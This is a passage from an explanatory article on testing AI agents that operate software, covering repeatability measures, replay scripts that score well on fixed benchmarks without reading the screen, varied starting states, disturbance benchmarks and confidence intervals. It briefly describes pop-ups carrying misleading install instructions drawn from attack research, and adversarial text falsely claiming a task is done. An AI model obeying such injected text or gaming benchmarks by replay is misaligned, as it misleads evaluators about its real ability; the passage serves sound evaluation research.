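| InternVL3.5-14B, OpenClaw | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Repetition is most informative for the mixed group. Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw succeeded in about 57% of its attempts at those tasks, so the outcome of a single run would have been close to random. More attempts at the never-solved tasks would probably have achieved little, and a developer would have to improve the agent or fix the task.

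In the same harness, GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of tasks at least once and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 85.2%, but the shares they solved every time differed by 20 percentage points. The choice between them would therefore matter much more to a user who needs every result to be right than to one who can pick the best of four.

These figures probably overstate how much the agents vary when nothing changes. The benchmark has 169 original tasks, each in four versions with different wording and details, such as file names, making 676 in all. Fu and colleagues define pass@4 and pass^4 over four attempts at a task, but every percentage they report for these measures corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 169, such as 144 for 85.2% and 99 for 58.6%. The four attempts were therefore probably one attempt at each version. If so, some of the mixed results come from the changed wording or details.

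Kamiński and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating identical tasks, and they found that success was similarly concentrated in certain tasks. Their best model must have succeeded in roughly 58–59% of single attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have solved about 20% of tasks three times in a row, but it solved 51%.

Repeating a task does not reveal a faulty checker, because the fault also repeats. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) reported that a newer model using only the screen, mouse and keyboard scored 69.2% on the 676 Mac tasks, with one attempt at each. It scored zero on all 12 tasks involving the Clock app. Its score of 72.7% on the 44 tasks in that category means that it passed the other 32. A broken check may explain this pattern. If so, four more attempts at each Clock task would also have scored zero, and the model would have appeared to fail those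 tasks consistently.

### A wider study of reliability

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rabanser and colleagues treat repeatability as one part of reliability. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which now have successors.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and running code. The second was 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 tasks in that set because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Because GAIA tasks use the live web, some of the variation in GAIA results may come from changes in web pages.

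The study has twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs agree in result, actions and cost | Low agreement in results for all models; costs vary widely, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Success with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests, relative to normal success | Near the maximum for failing tools and changed formats; large differences between models for reworded requests |
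| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Better average confidence in recent models; mixed ability to tell successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Fewer breaches in recent models; wrong payment amounts are the most common kind |

For agreement in results, they calculate

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

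where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. One dissenting run lowers the score to 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. The lamp agent, with four successes in five, would score 0.36. An agent that succeeds purely at random half the time averages 0.2 over five runs, because some tasks will come out five-nil or four-one by luck. A low score is therefore worse than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. The conference version also corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this measure, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

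Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the sequence in which they took them. For the lamp refund, an agent might read the customer's order before the policy in one run and after it in the next. This is harmless for a refund, though it makes the agent's work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful in tasks such as brainstorming, where users may leave this measure out.

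Average confidence can be misleading. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the failures. On GAIA, recent models got better at matching their average confidence to their average success, but not noticeably better at identifying which answers were wrong.

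The high scores with failing tools are weaker evidence that the agents can handle faults than they appear. The test software triggered a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent saw a fault only if all three retries failed, or in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that made ten calls would meet a fault in roughly one run out of five, so most runs in this condition were little different from normal runs. Rabanser and colleagues note that their perturbations cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

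GPT-4o produced the reworded requests, writing five versions of each instruction with typing errors, abbreviations and casual phrasing. Most leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can lead to a different search. However, the versions were not always equally hard. One example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a reworded version names Paris, which saves the agent a step.

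A tester needs the repeated runs to interpret such comparisons. With 26 tasks, one extra failure lowers the success rate by almost four percentage points. If an agent's success rate varies that much between runs under the same conditions, a four-point drop after rewording is no evidence that the wording mattered.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They leave out safety because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose more on both. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts these measures but reports each one separately, and it recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. Separate scores are more useful here because near-perfect results under rare faults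 could offset poor repeatability in an average.

### The agent that always fails

An agent that fails every run of every task has p = 0 on every task, so its outcome consistency is (0 − 1)², or 1, the best possible score. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, could not produce the commands that OpenClaw required and failed all the Mac tasks. Three invented agents, each with five runs of ten tasks, show how the measures differ.

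| Agent | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same six tasks every time | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Solves every task in three runs out of five | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Never solves anything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The first two agents have the same average but different outcome consistency, while the first and third have the same outcome consistency. Only the last two agents have the same pass^5. A tester who reports consistency should therefore always report the success rate too.

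Rabanser and colleagues intend this behaviour because they want reliability to be separate from capability. Predictable failures also have practical value. If an agent always fails on refunds to gift cards, a shop can send those orders to a person, but if the same number of failures fall on random orders, someone has to check every refund.

The design makes one of their findings harder to interpret. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the paper suggests this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. But smaller models also tend to fail more, and repeated failure raises the consistency score. The researchers themselves use repeated failure to explain why some models became more consistent on harder GAIA tasks. Comparing a smaller and a larger model only on tasks that both sometimes solve would help to separate the two explanations.

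A broader objection is that reliability needs no separate measure, because a sufficiently capable agent would succeed every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only as accuracy approaches 100%, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

The formula makes the objection somewhat stronger than that. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.04 at 60% success, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%, so more capable agents have to be more consistent well before their accuracy is perfect. On short desktop tasks, the best agents now score around 90%, which puts the minimum at about 0.64 and leaves much less room for inconsistency. On the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 fully completed at most 44%, which puts the minimum at about 0.01. At that level, you can tell almost nothing from the success rate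 about whether the agent would solve the same tasks again, and you can only find out by repeating the runs.

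## Varying the starting state

Suppose the agent refunds the lamp in all five runs. Each time, order 4817 was third in the list and the refund button was in the same place, so the tester knows only that the agent can do the job from that screen. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents work, makes the starting state part of a task's definition, so re-sorting the order list creates a new task. The shop's owner would consider it the same task and expect the agent to complete it. In the third stage, testers vary the starting state to check whether the agent can.

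### A script that never reads the screen

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (May 2026) showed that a test with a fixed starting state can require little of an agent. They recorded the taps, clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful runs and kept one recording per task. They then tested a script of about 1 MB that replays those actions in order without reading the screen.

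| Benchmark | Source of the recordings | Source model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

MobileWorld is a benchmark of phone tasks. D'Oro and colleagues used 96 of its 201 tasks and left out the rest, mostly because their own systems could not run them reliably. DigiWorld, their own benchmark, changes the starting state between runs. The half-point difference on OSWorld is about two tasks, so the script and the model effectively tied there. On MobileWorld, the script completed about eight more tasks than the model.

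### Why the script's score equals pass@k

The proof assumes that every run of a task begins in the same state and that the same actions always have the same effect. Suppose the source agent completes task i with probability pᵢ, and the tester records k independent runs.

1. A single run fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, so all k runs fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
2. At least one run therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. In that case the script has a successful recording to use, and otherwise it fails the task.
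3. Under the two conditions, a recording that worked once will always work. The script's chance of completing the task is therefore also 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
4. Averaging over all N tasks gives

expected score of the script = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] = pass@k of the source agent

The last step is the definition of pass@k. The score is an expected value because each script depends on which runs happened to succeed.

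If an agent completes a task 30% of the time, a script made from five recorded runs has an 83% chance of completing it (1 − 0.7⁵), and one made from 20 runs has a 99.9% chance. On average the script never does worse than the agent, because the chance that all k recorded runs fail, (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, is never larger than the chance that a single run fails, 1 − pᵢ. With enough recordings, the script will complete nearly every task that the agent can complete at all.

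For this reason, and because failed runs leave their effects behind, D'Oro and colleagues reject pass@k for agents that operate software. Developers can still use it in a sandbox to learn which tasks the agent is able to complete.

Real benchmarks meet the two conditions only approximately. A recorded click may come too early if a page loads slowly, and some OSWorld tasks use live websites. This may be one reason the script gained so little over its source on OSWorld. The gain would also be small if the model nearly always completed some tasks and nearly always failed the others, or if the script had few recorded runs to choose from.

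### Agents that do read the screen

The script proves that an agent can get a high score on a fixed benchmark without reading the screen, but not that leading models get their scores that way. Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out how to complete each OSWorld task before anyone could record its actions. On DigiWorld, where the recordings rarely worked, the same model still completed 45.7% of the tasks, so it must have been responding to what it saw.

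D'Oro and colleagues go further and argue that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent already has the right sequence of actions. A model would have to have learned these sequences in training, which is possible because recorded OSWorld runs are public. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used some of these recordings in an audit of failed runs. But the replay experiment does not measure how much any model has memorized. Neither does the gap between the model's scores on OSWorld and DigiWorld, because OSWorld has desktop tasks and DigiWorld has different tasks on a phone.

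Replaying recorded actions can be a reasonable way to save time, as people do with keyboard macros. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a memory for agents that stores each recording with the conditions under which it applies. If the current screen doesn't match those conditions, the agent goes back to working step by step. An agent like this could do well on a fixed benchmark by replaying its earlier runs, and only a changed starting state would show whether it can tell when to stop replaying.

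Testers can check more directly whether an agent depends on the usual start by keeping the goal and changing only the starting state. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *WorldGUI* with 111 tasks in Windows programs and on websites. They created 500 altered starting states by writing short scripts that act on the software before the agent takes over. In some, an unrelated page is open, so the agent has to take extra steps. In others, part of the task is already done, or there is a small change, such as the wrong tab being open.

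The best agent in their tests, GPT-5.1 in the team's own harness, completed 75 of the 111 tasks from the usual start (68%) but only 205 of the 500 altered versions (41%). People's success rate also fell with the altered starts, but only from 92% to 84%. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.1, and their success rates might fall less.

The agent completed 34% of the versions that needed extra steps, though the low score may partly reflect their greater difficulty. The versions with some of the work already done are more informative, because the agent completed only 52% of them even though they had fewer steps left. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a menu is already open, and an agent that follows its original plan clicks it again and closes it. The mix of tasks may differ between these groups, so the comparison with 68% is approximate.

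### How DigiWorld changes the state and keeps the task valid

DigiWorld has 15 Android apps, including ones for banking, email and ordering food. It contains 387 scenarios, which are task templates such as "send a certain amount to a certain person". D'Oro and colleagues vary each scenario in four ways, shown here with equivalents for the lamp refund.

| What varies | Example from DigiWorld | Equivalent in the lamp shop |
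|---|---|---|
| Task parameters | Send $50 to Alice, or $200 to Bob | Refund the $84 lamp, or a $32 clock |
| Data | 3 contacts, or 50 | A list of 5 orders, or 500 |
| Appearance | Light or dark colours | Light or dark colours |
| Opening screen | The home page, or the settings | The order list, or a customer's profile |

A configuration is one combination of these four factors. There are over 4,300 versions of the task parameters and about ten choices for each of the other three factors, giving more than 3.2 million valid configurations. The right answer can change with the data, so the checker computes it from the database each time. For example, "find the most recent transaction" has a different answer for each set of accounts.

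Random combinations can easily produce broken tasks. A configuration might ask the agent to send $200 from an account that holds $150, or to reply to an email from someone who isn't in the contacts. DigiWorld's software looks for three kinds of fault before any agent runs:

- To prevent incoherent tasks, it fills in names, rooms and account numbers from the database of the chosen configuration, so that an added message comes from a person who exists there.
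- To remove impossible tasks, it tests conditions such as whether the balance covers the transfer, whether the database holds enough records, and whether a list with a maximum length still has room.
- To remove tasks that are already done, it runs the checker on the untouched starting state and discards any configuration that passes.

For the lamp, these checks would confirm that order 4817 exists, that its price is within the refund limit, and that nobody has refunded it yet. They examine the data but do not carry out a solution in each of 3.2 million configurations, so they could miss a fault in the interface, such as a button label that is unreadable in one colour scheme.

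The checks for broken tasks are one of the paper's five design principles, whose initials spell PRISM. The other four are privileged verification (the checker reads the software's internal records), realistic apps, a sandbox that resets exactly to any chosen state, and multifactorial variability (variation in several independent factors). D'Oro and colleagues rated ten other benchmarks and found that none met all five principles. OSWorld fell short because it has no variation and only partially checks its starting states.

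These ratings come from the team that wrote the criteria and built a benchmark to meet them. DigiWorld's realism rating looks generous. The team rated a rival, OpenApps, only partly realistic because its apps are purpose-built and do not copy real products, but DigiWorld's apps are purpose-built too.

The variation defeated the script. Its few remaining successes were on simple tasks such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place in every configuration. AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a write-up of a talk by D'Oro, cautions that this result does not rule out other ways of gaming the benchmark.

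### Changing one thing at a time

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose text and appearance testers can change in a settings file. The researchers gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. The agents attempted each task in eight versions of the apps, including versions with a dark theme, a hard-to-read font, long descriptions, misleading text and a German translation.

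Kimi-VL, a small open model, averaged 63% success on its best app version and 4% on its worst. Claude Sonnet 4 sent a message correctly in 75% of runs on one version and 20% on another. For Kimi-VL and two other agents, the standard deviation of success across versions was more than twice that within a single version. These models are now old, but the study shows that an agent can be steady on one version of an app and unreliable on another.

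The effects differed between agents. The dark theme hurt UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, while Kimi-VL had the most trouble with German and adversarial text. A higher screen resolution usually helped UI-TARS but lowered its success in the dark theme. Testers therefore can't assume that a change is harmless just because another agent coped with it, or that two changes will have the same effects together as separately.

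The best and worst of eight versions will differ somewhat by chance, especially with only a few runs of each task. Chance cannot explain a gap of 59 points, but it might explain much of a smaller one. Some of the adversarial text also included a false claim that the task was already complete. An agent that stops because of this claim has a different weakness from one that cannot find a button in a dark theme.

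Ullrich and colleagues mostly changed one factor at a time in OpenApps, so they could link a drop in performance to its likely cause. DigiWorld's random combinations are better suited to estimating average success over many situations. D'Oro and colleagues have to pick out pairs of DigiWorld configurations that differ only in one factor to isolate its effect. However, they say OpenApps has no automated check that each generated task is valid.

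### How much three successes prove

Results in these tests vary because the agent may choose different actions from the same screen and because different starting states pose different problems. Each source of variation needs its own statistics.

For a single starting state, only the agent's own variation matters. Suppose it refunds the lamp in three runs out of three. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is

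p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. With p̂ = 1, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if three runs had proved that the agent never fails.

The Wald interval goes wrong because it uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary. The Wilson interval instead considers each possible true rate and keeps those that fit the observed result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this leads to a quadratic equation, with the solution

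centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

For three successes in three runs, z² is 3.84, so z²/n is 1.28 and z²/2n is 0.64. Then

centre = (1 + 0.64) / 2.28 ≈ 0.72

half-width = (1.96 / 2.28) × √(0 + 3.84/36) ≈ 0.28

If an agent succeeds in all three of its runs, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 44% to 100%. This width is reasonable, since an agent that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. Even 20 successes in 20 runs leave a lower limit of about 84%.

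A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, a share called its coverage. In simulations based on DigiWorld results with three runs per configuration, the Wald interval had 25% coverage, while the Wilson interval stayed close to 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval had 95.6% coverage on yes-or-no results with samples of 15.

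### Resampling scenarios, configurations and runs

The Wilson interval for the lamp covers only that one starting state. More runs would narrow it but would not show how the agent handles other order lists. The calculation for an average over many situations has to follow the benchmark's structure, where apps contain scenarios, scenarios have configurations, and configurations have runs.

D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling existing results. If an app has eight scenarios, the method draws eight at random, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. For each scenario drawn, it samples the available data sets, themes and other factors in the same way, and then the runs of each configuration. It averages the results within each app and then across apps. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the overall averages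 forms the interval.

They tested this on simulated benchmarks with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs of each.

| What the method resamples | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Resampling only the runs treats the 120 scenarios as the only tasks of interest. The resulting interval is fine for estimating how the agent does on exactly those tasks, but it is far too narrow for estimating how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, even with 9,720 runs in each simulated benchmark. The bootstrap never resamples the apps, so even the full interval does not cover how the agent would do in an app outside the 15 tested.

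The coverage figures also depend on how much the scenarios differ. In a simulation with smaller differences, resampling only the runs gave 60% coverage, while the full method gave 100%, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

An agent's own variation between runs is easy to mistake for an effect of the environment. D'Oro and colleagues measured the effect of each factor by comparing configurations that differed only in that factor and averaging the absolute differences in success rate. The averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, which they take as evidence that a benchmark should vary all the factors. But absolute differences cannot cancel out, so chance alone produces a positive average. If an agent succeeded half the time under both a light and a dark theme, the success rates from 20 runs of each would still differ by about 0.125 on average.

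In a separate calculation that corrected for run-to-run noise, DigiWorld found a standard deviation of only about 0.05 between configurations of the same scenario, compared with about 0.25 between scenarios in the same app. The choice of task therefore mattered much more than the starting state. WorldGUI found that the starting state had a much larger effect, perhaps because its designers chose many states that would interfere with the agent's plan, while DigiWorld combines ordinary ones.

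These two kinds of variation also affect how a tester should divide a fixed number of runs. Suppose a tester samples C starting states at random and runs each one R times. If v is the variance in success rate between states and w is the average variance between runs of the same state, the variance of the overall average is

v/C + w/(C × R)

For a total of 30 runs, the second term is the same however the tester divides them among states. The first term is smallest with 30 states and one run of each, so testing 30 order lists once each gives a better estimate of average success than testing one order list 30 times. Measuring pass^k still requires repeated runs of the same state.

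When comparing two agents, the tester should start both from the same states and measure the difference in their results on each task. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) does this by averaging the differences within each task and then calculating the uncertainty from the number of tasks, so 20 runs of each of ten tasks count as ten pieces of evidence, not 200.

### What fixed environments are good for

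A fixed environment makes it much easier to tell whether a new prompt has changed an agent's results. Chung and colleagues generate their test websites from a fixed seed, so the same actions always lead to the same outcome, and two runs can end differently only if the agent acted differently.

Tasks on live websites can break. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed runs from AssistantBench, which uses the open web, and found that five failed because the task was broken, for example by a dead search engine or a test to prove that the visitor is human. They found no broken tasks among 46 failures from WebArena and VisualWebArena, which use self-hosted copies of websites. However, a fixed website does not guarantee a fair score, because the checkers had wrongly rejected good work in eight of those 46 cases.

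In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that agents need deterministic environments in real use as well, because a small chance that a website responds wrongly at each step adds up over a purchase with many steps. This is a good reason to build more dependable services, but an agent that has to use today's websites still needs testing under current conditions.

Fixed environments also leave out some of what agents face in real use. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which uses fixed environments for both training and testing, lists live services, changing external data and interaction with real users among its poorly covered areas.

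Testers can combine variation with exact repetition. DigiWorld can reset to any of its configurations, so a developer can rerun an agent from the one where it failed. Testers need to decide how many fixed states to include and how to select them.

| Design | What it can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed state, repeated | How often the agent succeeds there, and whether a new prompt or harness helps | Success from any other state |
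| One factor changed at a time | The effect of that factor on a given agent | Effects that appear only when several factors change together |
| Random combinations of several factors | Average success over the states the tester built | Success in states outside that set |
| Live websites | Success on the real sites at the time of the test | Whether a later change in the score comes from the agent or the sites |

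## Disturbing the screen, the request or the tools

The fourth stage disturbs the screen, the request or the tools. For example, a stock notice covers the refund button, the request leaves out the order number, or a tool returns half an order record. The disturbance doesn't change the correct final result, which is still an $84 refund to the customer. The test is fair only if the agent still has some way to issue that refund.

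The benchmarks in this section also make some changes before the agent's first action, such as renaming a tool, but the same two conditions apply to them.

### Keeping the task solvable

Testers can easily break these conditions by accident, as four changes to the lamp refund show.

| Change | Version that keeps the task solvable | Version that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | A notice covers the refund button and has a working close button | The notice won't close, and there is no other way to issue the refund |
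| Renamed tool | The refund tool gets a meaningless name but keeps its description | The description disappears too, so the agent can only guess |
| Ambiguous request | "Refund the broken lamp", with order notes showing that only the lamp in order 4817 arrived cracked | The customer has two cracked lamps, and the agent has nobody to ask |
| Missing evidence | The order record comes back without the price, but the invoice has it | The agent can't find the price anywhere |

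If the task can no longer be solved, the agent should stop and report the problem. Testing for this requires a different checker, because the old one would fail an agent that stopped and pass one that guessed $84.

### Nine disturbances on the desktop

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, giving 3,321 disturbed tasks. Testers can adjust the disturbances in a settings file, for example by changing a pop-up's text or the step at which a window disappears. The table shows how the software injects each disturbance, with the success rates of two agents from 2025 that work from screenshots.

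| Disturbance | What the software does | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Pop-up | Draws a window on the screenshot | 10.3% | 15.5% |
| Resolution change | Resizes the screenshot | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Marks | Draws icons at random places on the screenshot | 23.3% | 20.4% |
| Subtitles | Writes text across the top or bottom of the screenshot | 22.8% | 19.3% |
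| Other apps | Opens an unrelated program at the start | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Accidental touch | Clicks a random button at a chosen step | 22.5% | 14.4% |
| Minimised app | Hides all windows at a chosen step | 20.8% | 15.2% |
| Network error | Blocks outside connections before the run | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| Verification | Locks the screen before the run | 10.5% | 9.4% |

Sun and colleagues report that UI-TARS-1.5-7B averages 18.7% under disturbance, but that average includes the clean score, measured without any disturbance. Over the nine disturbances alone, the average is 18.1%, about six points below the clean score. Nearly three-quarters of the loss comes from pop-ups, resized screenshots and locked screens, all of which are doubtful tests.

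The pop-up exists only in the image, so the agent can't close it. If the agent clicks "OK", the click goes to whatever is underneath in the real program. The default text tells the agent to click to install an extension. The design comes from research on attacking agents with pop-ups. The correct response is to ignore the window, so this test measures resistance to a misleading instruction more than the ability to clear an obstacle.

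The resolution change also affects only the image, whereas a real one would change both the screen and the screenshot. If the software halves the screenshot's width and height, a button at (800, 400) on the real screen appears at (400, 200). An agent that reads this position correctly will still click in the wrong place unless the harness converts the coordinates back, and the published pseudocode doesn't include that step.

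The lock screen needs a password the agent doesn't have, so ordinary tasks become impossible. Roughly 8% of OSWorld tasks are impossible by design, and an agent that gives up at the lock screen would pass those, so the agents' remaining successes may come largely from them. Cutting the network also makes any task that depends on a live website impossible.

Sun and colleagues also built an agent by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on disturbed screens. By default, the trained model both chooses the actions and serves as an "onlooker", which checks the starting state and describes what changed between screenshots. Success rose from 10.3% to 21.5% with pop-ups but only from 11.7% to 12.5% with resized screenshots, as one would expect if the coordinates were the problem. With the locked screen it rose from 10.5% to 20.2%, but in that test the onlooker reports the lock and the agent then works in a repaired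 environment. They also trained the agent on 128 tasks from the benchmark, so practice on the test tasks may explain some of its gains.

Under the other six disturbances, UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost an average of 2.4 points, or about nine tasks, which may be mostly ordinary variation between runs. UI-TARS-72B-DPO lost eight points after stray clicks. Stray clicks are better tests because they change the state of the computer and the agent can usually undo them. In one run, a stray click opened a menu while UI-TARS-1.5-7B was creating a file, and the agent moved on to saving the file even though it had not been created. In another, the software hid the windows, and the agent assumed that its own last action had closed them.

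Leading models now score above 80% on undisturbed OSWorld tasks, so these results say little about how well current agents cope.

### Interruptions on a phone

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts agents on Android with dialogs that the agents can answer. The benchmark has 152 tasks in widely used apps, including shopping, navigation and video apps. At each step, the software searches a text description of the screen for keywords that trigger a dialog. For example, if at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" appear in a navigation app, a dialog asks for permission to use the phone's location.

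If the agent accepts, the software opens the settings page, and if it refuses, the software closes the navigation app. Either way, the agent has to navigate back to the task. Other interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi, app crashes and update prompts.

| Model | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% |
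| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% |

Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The more lasting result is that agents handled interruptions better when they could dismiss them. When an update prompt offers both "Install Now" and "Close", agents usually press "Close". Chen and colleagues also tested dialogs that offered only the harder option, so the agent had to complete the installation and then return to its task. Of the tasks it had solved without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still solved 96% with two-button dialogs but only 41% with one-button dialogs. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the figures were 82% and 9%.

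Part of this drop comes from the extra work of installing an update. Even so, a tester who uses only pop-ups with a close button may learn little more than whether the agent habitually closes them.

Crashes caused a subtler problem. GPT-4o had typed a book title into a shopping app's search box when the software shut the app down. The model reopened the app and returned to the search page, but pressed the search button without retyping the title. Its record of earlier steps showed that it had entered the title, and it didn't notice that the box now contained a suggested search.

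### Disturbing one tool call at a time

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested the same idea on tool-using agents. They built 40 simple tools that always return the same output for the same input, and used 16 of them in the main experiment. Each test follows these steps:

1. The software starts with a clean task. In one example, a user wants directions from a hotel to an expo by metro. The right tool calculates a route, while a similar one only estimates the travel time. The software runs the right tool and stores the result as the expected answer.
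2. It disturbs the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output or the way the tool runs.
3. It does so at light, medium or heavy severity. A scoring rule checks that each version is stronger than the one before.
4. The model calls a tool. If the disturbance affects what comes back, the model then has to work out the right result from the disturbed response.
5. A program compares the model's tool, arguments and final result with the expected answers.

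Applying 14 kinds of disturbance, each at three severities, to 48 clean tasks makes 2,016 disturbed tests. Adding 48 clean tests for each of the four families of disturbance brings the total to 2,208 tests per model, or 15,456 results across the seven models.

| Family | Kinds of disturbance | Example for the lamp refund | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 97.9% |
| Tool interface | Unfamiliar names, vaguer descriptions, lookalike tools | The refund tool has an internal code as its name | 91.8% |
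| Request | Indirect wording, missing details, distractions, contradictions | The customer also talks about an undamaged lamp | 77.3% |
| Tool output | Rearranged fields, missing fields, wrong values, competing results | The order record contains two prices | 45.5% |
| Running of the tool | Unavailable service, conflicting attempts, unclear error reports | The tool times out after returning part of a receipt | 68.8% |

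Average success fell to 86.9% under light disturbances, 72.4% under medium ones and 49.1% under heavy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best across the four families, with 76.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 66.4%. Both models now have successors.

A more severe disturbance was not always harder for the models. An explicit failure message can be easier to interpret than a mixture of old and new data, even though the scoring rule counts the failure message as more severe.

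### Tracing a failure to its earliest stage

The visible error in a tool call may not be the original mistake. Suppose the shop has tools with similar names for refunds and store credit. The agent picks the store-credit tool and fills in the customer number it requires. The checker tests for an order number, so the call appears to have a wrong argument, but the agent's mistake was choosing the wrong tool.

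Zheng and colleagues use a program with fixed rules to trace failures back. It first finds the visible error by checking whether the model made a call, used a valid format, chose the right tool and gave the right arguments, and whether the final step succeeded. It then consults a list of the errors that each family of disturbance should cause directly and the later errors that may follow. If the visible error is one of those later errors, the program assigns the failure to the earliest stage that could have caused it.

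The traced cause differed from the visible error in 64% of failures when the disturbance affected how the tool ran, but in only 0.3% when it affected the tool's output. These figures depend partly on the researchers' own list of expected errors, so they need a separate check.

To test the tracing, the researchers checked whether correcting the traced mistake would have rescued each of 98 failed runs, and found that it would have for 71. But 48 of the runs had only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 runs in which one error had led to another are a better test, and 23 of those recovered. None of the 22 runs with several independent errors recovered.

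Tracing can also help a developer choose a fix. GPT-5.4 mini solved 21 of 30 tasks with disturbed tool names, and the researchers traced the failures to its choice of tool. When they added a familiar name next to each disturbed one, it solved all 30. In another 30 tasks with disturbed requests, many of the wrong arguments also came from choosing the wrong tool. The model solved 21 of these tasks whether or not it was told to reason more carefully about the arguments.

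### Why damaged tool outputs caused most failures

An agent can still use a renamed tool's description and list of arguments as clues to its purpose. It has fewer clues when a tool's output is damaged, and must decide which parts to believe. In real work, the agent could call the tool again or check another record. *ToolRobustBench* allows only one tool call per task, which probably makes damaged outputs harder to handle than they would be in a longer run.

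Missing evidence was by far the hardest disturbance, with an average success rate of 14.2%. Without it, the average for disturbed tool outputs would be about 56%, still the lowest of the four families.

Some of the tasks with missing evidence were not solvable. A human annotator judged whether the original answer was still recoverable from each of 60 damaged outputs.

| Severity | Outputs from which a person could recover at least part of the answer | Tasks solved by at least one of the seven models |
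|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures do not come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. That is reasonable at light severity, where the annotator could recover something from every output, yet on more than half the tasks all seven models failed. At heavy severity, the annotator could recover nothing from 13 of the 20 outputs. An agent that reported that the information was missing would have been right, but the checker would have failed it.

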